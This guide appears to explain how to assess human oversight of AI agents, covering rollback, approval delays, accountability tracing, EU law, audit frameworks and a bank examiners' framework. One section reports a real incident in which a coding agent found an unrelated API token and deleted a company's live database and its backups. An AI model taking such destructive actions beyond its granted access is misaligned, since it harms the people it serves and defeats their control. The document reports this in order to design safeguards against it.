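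If an agent paid a claim at 2:30 and the insurer restores its database to its 2:10 state, the claim will appear unpaid and an agent may pay it again. This problem is common with agents because a single task can change a database, a bank balance and a customer's inbox.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, separates three operations that people call rollback: reverting what an agent has stored, undoing a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any of the three, and undoing outside effects is the rarest. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes an "undo" button of the first type. A user can ask in ordinary language to restore an earlier version of an agent's memory, but the system does not try to undo effects on outside services. If a product is said to have an undo function, an assessor should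 ask which of these operations it covers.

The insurer may not know which actions took effect. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an error message from an outside service does not prove that the action had no effect. If a payment request returns an error, staff have to check with the bank before repeating or reversing the payment.

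Undoing an agent's change can also erase other people's later work. In one experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited another paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the later edit every time. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's change, but it left the decision to a person when both edits were on the same line. In another experiment, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its original state but also deleted the row. A test that only compares the restored records with the earlier ones would count this as a success, which is why the fourth step matters.

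According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with other agents that were working at the same time. At the insurer, one agent might enter a wrong damage estimate, a second might use it to set a payment, and a third might write to the customer. Correcting the estimate would not correct the payment or the message to the customer.

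### How PocketOS lost its database and got it back

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a credential problem in PocketOS's staging environment, which is meant for testing, and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that gives software access to a service, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. A single request to Railway, which hosted the database, erased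 the live data in nine seconds. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) adds that the volume had the same name in the staging and live environments.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway's help page includes the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", but Crane considered the warning buried. The most recent backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. On Saturday, rental businesses had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The payment service kept billing some newer customers who no longer had accounts in the restored database.

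Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had written that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while the older route that the agent used deleted it at once. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and it recovered the data. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to every route and to the backups.

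Crane was an angry customer and Railway had a reputation to protect, but they agree on most of the facts, including that the restore was fast. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that it took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in contact. Crane had written to the chief executive on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but announced the recovery only on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates the announcement to Monday. PocketOS therefore waited about two days or more for its data, and almost all of that time passed before the successful restore began.

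Fairly simple tests would have exposed each weakness:

| Weakness | Test that would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| A token in an unrelated file could delete live data | Search everything the agent can read for credentials, and try each one on a dummy volume |
| Staging and live volumes shared a name | Create a pair of dummy volumes with one name, delete the staging one and see whether the other survives |
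| One route deleted at once, while another allowed 48 hours | Delete a dummy volume by every available route and try to get it back |
| The backups disappeared with the data | Delete a dummy volume that has backups, then try to restore one |
| The newest backup elsewhere was three months old | Restore yesterday's data without using the volume's own backups |
| After 30 hours, nobody could tell Crane whether recovery was possible | Ask the hosting company on a Saturday to recover a dummy volume, and time it |

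An organization can run all of these tests without an AI agent. A careless employee with the same token could have done the same damage, but would have been less likely to search for a token.

### Software that undoes what agents do

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built STRATUS, a team of agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. It allows an action only if the action has a matching undo. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Before each repair, it records the system's state and scores how serious the fault is. If the score is worse after the repair, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. In one example, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30 and the undo brings it back to 15. The agents can then try something else. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents.

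STRATUS assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that every undo works perfectly. The insurer can't lock staff and customers out of its claims while an agent works. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult when outside systems are involved.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs each of an agent's actions and looks for an action that would reverse it, such as canceling a flight the agent booked. When an action fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative. If that fails too, it undoes the earlier actions in reverse order. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The researchers made the third booking fail, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With the software, the agent canceled both in two of three attempts. Ordinary agents failed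 all three, even with instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method failed all three attempts, including RAC.

Three attempts are too few to rank the methods, but using a more capable model clearly wasn't enough to solve the problem. The software is also dangerous because, if it can't find an opposite for an action, it treats the action as having had no effects by default. At the insurer, it could declare a rollback successful without mentioning a medical report sent to a stranger. An assessor should test any undo tool on an action that can't be remedied and check that the tool says so.

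*NaSh* (2025), a design for controlling a computer in ordinary language, proposes that outside services offer a way to undo each request and state its limits, such as a deadline. Some services might undo an action without refunding its cost, and others might not offer an undo.

### Before the action takes effect

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that rollback is reliable. Rollback requires clearly defined "safe states" to return to, which they argue may be impossible when agents take consequential and irreversible actions. They also criticize the EU's AI Act for assuming that people can halt and reverse what agents do.

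The insurer's 90 irreversible actions support their argument. These actions make up only 4 percent of the total but may cause most of the harm, and better backups would not help with any of them. But the insurer can still stage such an action, delay it or require approval before it takes effect.

Staging means preparing an action without carrying it out. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back all of an agent's outside effects until the whole task has been checked, then releases or blocks them together. If an AI agent were handling an insurance claim, its payment and its letter to the customer would both go out or neither would. Staging is harder when the agent needs an answer partway through the task, such as when it asks a customer for a missing document.

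Delaying irreversible actions leaves time to notice a fault before they take effect. Suppose 60 of the 90 irreversible actions were payments. If the insurer had held every payment for two hours, all 60 would still have been in the queue when it stopped the agents after 90 minutes. The delay has to be longer than the time to containment, so the insurer should base it on the containment times measured in its drills. A two-hour delay would not help with a fault that nobody notices for a week. It would also make customers wait, so the insurer might need to exempt urgent payments.

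Those exempt payments could require approval instead. The *Five-Plane* architecture requires explicit authorization for any action that nobody can compensate for. But the insurer's reviewers catch only 70 percent of bad actions, so for large payments that aren't urgent, the insurer could use both approval and a delay.

People can also become less careful when actions are easy to undo. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that developers may put less effort into oversight, and users into monitoring, if someone else bears the cost of undoing mistakes. The insurer's managers might likewise raise the agents' payment limit because every payment now waits for two hours. If nobody checks the queue, the delay makes customers wait longer without making them safer. An assessor can put a faulty dummy payment in the queue and see whether anyone removes it within two hours.

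## Who answers for the agents and who may stop them

A stop button or a two-hour payment delay works only if somebody knows that using it is their job. Most organizations can produce a chart showing who has this job. An assessor can test the chart by picking something an agent did and looking for the person who answers for it.

### Tracing an action to a person

The assessor picks an action from the records of the system it affected, such as a payment in the payment system, and asks who was responsible for it at the time. At the hypothetical insurer, 70 percent of the agents' actions only read files or write notes, and a random sample of 20 actions would include about one that needed approval. Most of the sample should therefore come from payments, refusals and changes of bank details, and a few actions should come from holiday weeks.

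For each action, the assessor checks five things:

1. **There is a named person.** The log identifies the agent, the inventory gives its owner, and the staff list shows that the owner still works there. "The automation team" is not a person.
2. **The person knew.** Call the owner and ask which agents they answer for. "Did you know that you're responsible for this agent?" is a worse question, because hardly anyone will say no.
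3. **The person has the time and skill.** Show them the claim file and ask whether the agent's action was right. Then look at their diary. The owner of 15 agents answers for 3,000 actions a day, which nobody can do in an hour a week.
4. **The person can stop the agent without asking anyone.** Watch them stop a test agent with their own login.
5. **Stopping it won't cost them.** Find out how the company sets their bonus, and what happened to the last few people who stopped an agent.

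Passi and Singh likewise want deployers to specify who can halt an agent or revoke its credentials, and to give those people time for it. Suppose the insurer's 20 actions come out like this (invented figures, each row counting only the actions that passed the rows above):

| Check | Actions that pass, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The organization chart shows a responsible manager | 20 |
| The trace reaches a named person who still works there | 17 |
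| That person knew | 14 |
| They have the time and skill | 9 |
| They can stop the agent without permission | 4 |
| Stopping it won't cost them | 3 |

Someone who read only the chart would report full coverage. The 20 actions may lead to just five or six managers, so the assessor should count people as well as actions and shouldn't treat 3 out of 20 as a precise rate. The table is more useful for showing what to fix. The two most common reasons the trace fails, with five cases each, are that owners lack the time or skill and that they need permission to stop an agent. The insurer could reduce both problems by giving owners more time and the right to stop their own agents.

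Owners should have the right to stop agents without asking permission, because asking takes time. In the insurer's drill, deciding took 12 of the 90 minutes, long enough for 60 agents with a shared fault to take another 300 actions. Nervous owners might stop agents needlessly and delay honest customers' claims. The insurer can limit needless stops and the delays they cause by letting each owner stop only their own agents and requiring permission only to restart them.

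Some needless stops are unavoidable. Bad actions are so rare that more than half of the rejections by the insurer's reviewers are already wrong, and people who stop agents will face the same problem. If the insurer punishes staff for every unnecessary stop, they will probably make fewer necessary ones too. An assessor who finds that nobody has stopped an agent all year can't tell from the records whether the agents were faultless or the staff were afraid to stop them. An unannounced drill can help the assessor find out.

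### Three lines, or one team

Many large companies, especially in finance, divide responsibility for risk among "three lines". The first line is the people who run an activity and are responsible for its risks. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits and check that the first line follows them. The third is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board rather than to the managers it audits. At the invented insurer, the claims department would run the agents, the risk department would decide which actions need approval, and internal audit would carry out tracing tests.

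Now suppose one automation team does all of this. The volume of claims rises by 20 percent, which brings the reviewers to 90 cases an hour, the most they can handle. To shorten the queue, the team sends 4 percent of actions to reviewers instead of 5. The reviewers then get 72 cases an hour, and the queue almost disappears. But 144 actions a day that reviewers would have checked now go ahead unchecked. If 2 percent of those are bad, about three bad actions go through each day, two of which the reviewers would have caught.

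The team's monthly report shows a short queue and a detection rate of 70 percent. Both figures are correct, and the team finds no errors when it audits its own report, but nobody outside the team knows that the insurer is taking more risk. If the lines had been separate, the risk department would have had to agree to the change, and an auditor could have compared the rule in force in March with the one in June.

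The risk department can be separate from the claims department without being independent of it. It may see only the dashboards that the claims department builds for it, or its head may get a bonus for the money the agents save. An assessor can check whether the risk department agreed to the last change to the approval rule before it took effect or heard about it afterwards. The assessor can also ask for an example of something the risk department refused. Internal audit should also be able to get the agents' logs without going through the people who run the agents.

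The only employees who understand an AI agent system may be the ones who built it, so auditors will need their help. The auditors should still choose the test cases themselves and keep the answers secret.

Each of the three lines may assume that another has done the checking. For example, reviewers may approve quickly because the risk department has a monitor, while the risk department may be less careful because there are reviewers. A tracing test helps because it has to end with one person's name. A small company may not be able to afford three departments, but it can ask an outsider to do the audit.

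### People who take the blame

A person named as responsible for an agent may be there mainly to take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an automated system but is held responsible when it fails, which protects the system at that person's expense. Elish also calls these operators "liability sponges" because they take on blame that nobody else has clearly accepted. People can end up in this role by accident or by design.

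One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But other people had designed the control room, and the managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about the clogged pipe where the trouble started.

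The case of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is harder. According to Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. Uber settled with the family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin argues that people predictably lose attention when they have to watch a system that rarely fails. The driver isn't blameless, but a company that gives someone such a job can foresee that their attention will lapse.

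An assessor can tell a careless overseer from a crumple zone by testing whether other competent people in the same job would have done better. Suppose one of the insurer's reviewers approves a large payment to a bank account that a fraudster changed the day before. The assessor plants ten similar cases in the ordinary queue, and the other reviewers miss seven. The fault then lies mostly in what the screen shows or how much time reviewers have, and disciplining one person won't correct it. The insurer's six reviewers already approve 3.6 bad actions a day between them, or three a week each. A reviewer who loses their job over one of these was probably unlucky that it became public.

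Several signs are visible before anything goes wrong:

- The person signs for more actions than anyone could read.
- They can reject a single case but can't change the payment limit, the approval rule or the number of reviewers.
- Either choice can get them into trouble. Htin describes social workers who are blamed for ignoring the data if they override an algorithm and a tragedy follows, and blamed for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates.
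- Incident reports keep ending with "retrain the reviewer". The assessor can read the last ten and count how many led to a change in the agents, their limits or the workload.

Companies can benefit when a person with limited control takes the blame. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* warns that designers have an incentive to give a driver just enough control for a court to hold the driver at fault. An "approve" button on an agent's payment could similarly shift blame to the person who clicks it.

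Htin would put more of the legal duty on the deployer. Courts often judge negligence with the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*. The insurer's rule that owners need permission to stop an agent is a simple example, again with invented figures. The 12-minute wait allows 300 more actions. If 4 percent of those are irreversible and each costs €2,000, *L* is €24,000. With one such fault every two years, *P* is 0.5 a year, so the expected loss is €12,000 a year. If dropping the rule led to two needless stops a year at €3,000 each, *B* would be €6,000 a year, which is less than the expected loss, so keeping the rule would be negligent.

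Real cases are rarely so clear. Htin argues that *B* is largely undefined for AI, since nobody knows how much effort it takes to check a system whose workings people can't inspect. Htin also argues that courts may judge by hindsight, and proposes defining the deployer's duty as things a court can verify, such as whether the company designed the overseer's job around human abilities and trained people on what the system's failures look like.

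### What EU law asks of deployers

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets out the duties of organizations that deploy high-risk AI systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. The right-hand column below shows how the main duties would apply to the invented insurer.

| The deployer must | What an assessor could check |
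|---|---|
| Use the system according to the provider's instructions | Do the agents do anything the instructions don't cover? |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Tracing tests and seeded tests |
| Ensure that input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative | Do the agents get this year's policy terms? |
| Monitor the system, and if it may present a risk as the Act defines it, suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority | Who would order the suspension, and how quickly? |
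| Report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities | Do staff have the contact details, and do they work? |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them | Ask for the log of one payment from five months ago |
| Tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them | Read the letter that a customer received |

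The second duty largely overlaps with the tracing test, but the Act sets no number of reviewers and no minimum detection rate, and it expressly lets deployers organize their own resources. A company that catches 90 percent of bad actions and one that catches 30 percent could therefore both claim to comply.

The six-month retention period for logs is a minimum and may be too short. Anthropic found the fourth of its testing incidents in August, but it had happened in January. A deployer that deleted its logs after six months might have had no logs of such an incident left to examine.

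Under a partial exception, financial institutions meet the duty to monitor by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. An assessor would also have to examine a qualifying insurer's compliance with those rules.

Article 26 may not apply to the invented insurer. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Nannini and colleagues write that a customer-service agent can become high-risk if it is part of credit or insurance decisions. But for insurance, the Act's list as adopted in 2024 includes only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Agents that settle claims for burst pipes are probably not on that list, although an assessor could still use Article 26 as a checklist.

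The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The regulation cites missing standards and late national authorities as the reasons. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates.

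All deployers, whether or not their systems are high-risk, already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". Under the amended text, they need not guarantee any particular level of it. An insurer could meet this duty with a training course and still have reviewers who miss most planted errors.

### What the contract has to secure

Nannini and colleagues distinguish the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the agent built on it, and the deployer. These may be three separate companies, or one company may hold more than one role.

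The insurer's role affects what the law will do for it. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components must have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. An insurer that builds a high-risk agent could rely on this when it negotiates with the AI company. The article doesn't require the same agreement between the provider of a finished agent and its deployer, so an insurer that buys one has to negotiate these terms for itself. The most important ones correspond to tests in the earlier sections:

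- **Logs.** Article 26 covers only logs under the deployer's control, and the vendor may hold the rest. The contract should say what the vendor records, how long it keeps the records and how quickly it hands them over. The assessor can request the log of one old action and time the reply.
- **Incident notice.** The contract should define an incident, name a recipient and set a deadline. A deadline that runs from discovery is no help if the vendor discovers nothing for months, so the insurer still needs its own monitoring. It should also ask to hear about serious faults that other customers find in the same model.
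- **Changes to the model.** The insurer's seeded test takes ten working days and its check of unreviewed actions takes 26. If the vendor gives a week's notice of a new model, the insurer will put it to work before finishing either.
- **Help with stopping.** The vendor should provide a number that someone answers at night, and cut off the agents' access to the model on request.
- **Inspection.** Passi and Singh advise making independent assessment rights a condition of adopting an agent, because after a failure the deployer would otherwise depend on the vendor's goodwill.

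Contracts also settle who pays. If a clause makes the vendor liable, the insurer may recover its money, but that doesn't undo the disclosure of a customer's medical report to a stranger. A large AI company may also refuse to change its standard terms for a small insurer. The assessor should then record which tests the insurer can't perform, and the insurer can give the agents less authority.

### What organizations say about themselves

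Surveys cover these arrangements more broadly but less reliably. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports that 98 percent of executives said their organization had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Twenty-six percent reported having a board committee for AI. Respondents most often named the chief information or technology officer as the person assigned responsibility for adverse outcomes from AI agents, but only 17 percent did so.

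IBM commissioned the survey from the research company Censuswide. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives from September 14 to 24, at organizations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nordqvist also notes that IBM has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI technology and consulting.

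Every company could have one clear owner for its agents, with some choosing the technology chief and others the head of risk or of operations. With at least six roles to choose from, none would need to score above 17 percent. The figure therefore doesn't mean that only 17 percent of these companies know who is responsible. It also covers all respondents, though only 35 percent said they had agents in production. IBM's reading, that there is no clear consensus on accountability, is reasonable if it means consensus across companies, but the figure doesn't show confusion inside any one of them.

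Vanson Bourne asked about confusion more directly in a separate survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, in North America, Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 37 percent said AI had confused who owns a decision. The 87 percent in the title said their organization needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. The article quotes the head of the technology consultancy Avanade but doesn't state who paid for the survey. Pogorelec notes about the questions on autonomy that managers were describing their own teams, so their answers show what they believe is running.

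Other answers in the IBM survey are just as easy to misread:

| Answer | A worrying reading | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| 80% said an AI incident reached the board or top executives in the past year | Serious failures are common | Staff report problems upward, as they should |
| 40% of those changed AI policy or governance frameworks in response | Most learned nothing | Many fixed the software or retrained staff, and the policy was sound |
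| 29% expect to need the ability to halt agents at once across the company | Most don't care about stopping them | Some already have it, or thought other needs more pressing |

Vendor oversight looks weaker, by executives' own account. In the IBM survey, 54 percent acknowledged gaps in how their governance covers the AI of key vendors and partners, 21 percent continuously monitored third-party AI risk, and 13 percent applied independent assurance or certification requirements. TechRepublic's *IBM Report* (2026) describes an earlier IBM study with Oxford Economics, in which about 90 percent of executives in Europe, the Middle East and Africa did not fully understand their dependencies on AI vendors, models and infrastructure. People have less reason to invent a weakness than a strength, so these admissions deserve somewhat more trust than the 98 percent. But the 90 percent result depends on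 the word "fully", a standard few executives would meet for any kind of dependency.

A larger sample wouldn't solve these problems. If IBM's respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 17 percent would be only about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty is about what the answers mean and whether an executive would know if the company's oversight had failed. Surveys can show that few respondents claim a practice, or that executives are worried, but they are weak evidence of whether a practice works.

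An assessor can learn more by asking several people in one company the same question separately. At the invented insurer, that might be the board member for AI risk, the head of claims, the technology chief and a reviewer on the late shift. If they name different people, the insurer has a problem that a single survey answer would have hidden. If they all name the same person, the assessor can call that person and begin the trace.

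## How internal-control frameworks test oversight

Accountants have spent decades checking whether people in a company follow its rules, and an assessor can use many of their methods to check the rules for AI agents. Internal control is everything a company's board, managers and staff do to make it reasonably likely that the company runs well, reports accurately and obeys the law. For example, a rule that a person must approve large payments is one control.

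### Five components, as questions about agents

The best-known framework comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five associations of accountants, auditors and financial executives. Its 2013 version divides internal control into five components and 17 principles. Each component leads to a question about the invented insurer's agents:

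| Component | Question | How an assessor could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Does each agent have an owner with the skill and authority to change it? | The tracing test |
| Risk assessment | Does someone reconsider what could go wrong before an agent changes? | Compare the dates of the last five changes with the dates of the risk reviews |
| Control activities | Do approvals, limits and stop procedures prevent or correct bad actions? | Seeded tests and drills |
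| Information and communication | Do reviewers and managers get what they need in time to use it? | Follow one alert from the monitor to a person |
| Monitoring activities | Does anyone check that the other controls still work? | Ask which control these checks last found broken |

("Monitoring" in COSO's vocabulary means checking the controls, not watching the agents.)

The components depend on one another. The insurer's reviewers may be skilled and unhurried, but if nobody tells them the policy terms changed in January, they will approve payments under last year's terms.

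COSO issued guidance in February 2026 for AI systems that generate text, code or actions, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), keeps COSO's 2013 framework and sorts uses of AI into eight types by what the system does, because products change too quickly to sort by name. Two of the types fit the insurer: automated transaction processing, for which COSO's examples include insurance claims, and agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input.

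COSO recommends simulating a change to how agents route work before it goes live, and having more than one person approve it. It also recommends treating prompts like any other controlled setting, with a version history, approvals and a plan for reverting changes. I think the advice on prompts is the most useful addition, because editing one sentence of an agent's instructions can change thousands of claim decisions, and a company's ordinary records of software changes may not include that edit.

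COSO also asks for more evidence when managers *rely* on AI. Suppose an AI system matches accounting entries to documents. A manager relies on it if they approve the entries from its output alone, but not if they have someone redo a sample of the matches. When managers rely on AI, the company should record the prompt, settings and model version, justify its sampling, resolve exceptions and keep the evidence. COSO applies this definition only to controls over financial reporting, but such reliance is a common weakness in oversight. For example, a reviewer at the insurer who reads only the agent's summary of a claim is relying on the agent to check its own work.

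### Testing one control

Suppose one of the insurer's controls requires a person to approve every payment above €1,000 before the money leaves. The agents propose 300 such payments a day, or 75,000 in a year of 250 working days (all figures here are invented).

An auditor starts with design effectiveness, which is whether the control would work if everyone followed it. The usual method is a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one real payment from start to finish with the people who handled it. An agent proposes €2,400 for a burst pipe, the software holds the payment because it exceeds the limit, a reviewer opens the file and clicks "approve", and the money leaves. Along the way, the auditor asks:

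- Who can change the €1,000 limit, and can that person also approve payments?
- Can an agent get around the limit, for example by splitting a payment?
- What happens to a waiting payment if the approval software fails?
- Does the reviewer's screen show enough to recognize a wrong payment?

If the answers reveal a hole, the insurer should repair it before anyone spends time on a sample.

To test operating effectiveness, the auditor draws 60 payments at random from the whole year. For each, the auditor checks that an authorized reviewer approved it under their own login, for the amount paid, before the money left. The list of payments has to come from the payment system, because the approval log would leave out any payment that nobody approved.

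Fifty-nine payments pass, and one for €3,100 has no approval. The claims manager calls it a glitch, but until someone explains the missing approval, the auditor can't ignore the payment or replace it with another. The approval software had been down for 40 minutes that afternoon, and the payment system released everything it received during the outage. Staff had said in the walkthrough that payments would wait. The auditor could have found this flaw by switching off the approval software in a test copy.

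Next, the auditor compares all 75,000 payments with the approval log by computer and finds 75 without approval, from three outages that lasted two hours in total. The auditor was lucky to get one in the sample, because a random sample of 60 misses all 75 about 94 percent of the time. Once the data are in one place, checking every payment for an approval takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to sample for that part of the test.

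### Grading what the auditor finds

Auditors of financial reporting sort control problems into three grades. The definitions below paraphrase the PCAOB's audit standard, and the examples are from the invented insurer.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The control's design or operation doesn't let staff prevent or find errors in the accounts in time | A reviewer approved two payments in the week after moving to another department |
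| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for the people who oversee financial reporting to know about | Payments go out without approval whenever the approval software is down |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that nobody will prevent or find a material error in the accounts in time | One person can raise the limit to €1 million alone, and nobody compares payments with claims |

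The grade depends on what could have happened as well as what did. The 75 payments averaged €3,000 each and came to €225,000. If the insurer's auditor treats errors above €5 million as material, the approval software would have to be down for more than five working days before that much money left without approval. The six reviewers would notice their empty queue long before then, so the auditor would probably not call this a material weakness. That could change if the reviewers worked only on Mondays, because an outage could then go unnoticed for days.

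### Perfect signatures and poor judgment

Suppose the insurer makes payments wait during outages, and next year all 75,000 have a valid approval. The control has a perfect record. But if 2 percent of the proposed payments are bad and the reviewers catch 70 percent of those, as they did in their seeded test, they still approve 450 bad payments a year, each with the right signature at the right time.

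The auditor's checks covered who approved a payment and when, not whether the approval was right. An experienced claims handler could decide the 60 sampled claims again in four hours, but only about 0.6 percent of approved payments are bad, so there is a 69 percent chance that the sample contains no bad payments. In the seeded test, reviewers missed 18 of 60 planted cases. To find 18 such misses among approved payments, the handler would have to redo about 2,900 of them, which would take more than 190 hours.

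The PCAOB has told auditors that a sign-off by itself is little or no evidence that a review works, and that they need to look at what the reviewer examined and questioned. COSO lists automation bias among the risks of using AI for judgments and forecasts. Yet one of the measures it suggests for such uses is the percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off. A team that approves everything would score 100% on this measure. COSO also recommends reviewing the effectiveness of the people who operate a control, and a seeded test would fit into that review.

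The grades don't help much either. Even if all 450 payments were entirely wrong, they would total €1.35 million, well below the €5 million that counts as material. An auditor could know about all of them and still correctly report no material weakness. Wrongful refusals cost the insurer nothing at first and may matter even less to its accounts, though they matter a lot to the customers. An assessor of oversight can borrow the three grades but has to define "material" in terms of harm, for example as any fault that could cause 50 claims to be wrongly refused before someone notices.

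### What a SOC 2 report covers

The insurer can't audit the company that sells it the agents, so it will probably ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. In this report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a service provider's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, one of COSO's sponsors. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the provider chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. Processing integrity, which is whether the system processes data completely, accurately and on time, comes closest to what the insurer wants to know about its agents.

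A type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and results. If a vendor wrote its procedures in May and had a type 1 examination on June 1, the report would show that the procedures were suitable and in place that day, but not whether anyone still followed them in July.

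The provider's management describes the system that the auditor examines, and so decides much of the scope. The insurer's agents can fall outside it in several ways:

| Part of the report | How it could leave the agents out |
|---|---|
| Period | It runs from January to June, and the vendor launched the agents in September |
| System description | It covers the hosting platform but not the agents that run on it |
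| Criteria | It covers security only, so nobody tested whether agents process claims accurately |
| Suppliers | It excludes the controls of the AI company that provides the model |
| Customer's duties | It assumes that customers check the agents' decisions themselves |

None of this is improper, because the report discloses its scope, but the vendor may say only that it "has SOC 2" on its sales page. Readers may also miss the implication of the last row, that even an excellent report may depend on the insurer's six reviewers, whom the vendor's auditor has never met. An assessor should list every duty the report leaves to the customer and find out who at the insurer performs it.

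### The US bank examiners' framework

Bank supervisors have recently started to adapt their examinations to agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published *Super Intelligence* (2026) on November 4. It is a framework for examiners who look at how banks use SI, the federal term for AI, and it mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. The OCC prepared it with help from AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the content.

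The OCC's overarching principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow, and that the sophistication of the technology matters less. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it adds to risks that banks already manage, such as credit, compliance and operational risk.

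Sixteen components fall under six pillars, and two of the components appear under two pillars each. The last two columns below are suggestions for turning each pillar into a test and don't come from the framework.

| Pillar | Components | Evidence to request | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | The list of what each agent may do | How many forbidden dummy actions succeed |
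| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | Each agent's rating, with reasons | The share of agents rated since their last change |
| Control | Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls, model risk, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Approval logs, permissions, training records | Detection and false-alarm rates |
| Oversight | Governance, human controls (again), performance monitoring, reporting | Names of owners, reports to the board | The share of actions that lead to a person who can stop the agent |
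| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity (again) | Records of drills and restores | Time to containment, time to restore |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit | Test plans, audit findings, vendors' SOC 2 reports | Days from a model change to the next test |

Other questions still need an examiner's judgment, such as whether a risk rating is right or whether the board understands what it reads. Whether a bank knows who is accountable for its agents is easy to test. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, challenges bankers to name the person accountable for every agent in their critical processes "without making a phone call first".

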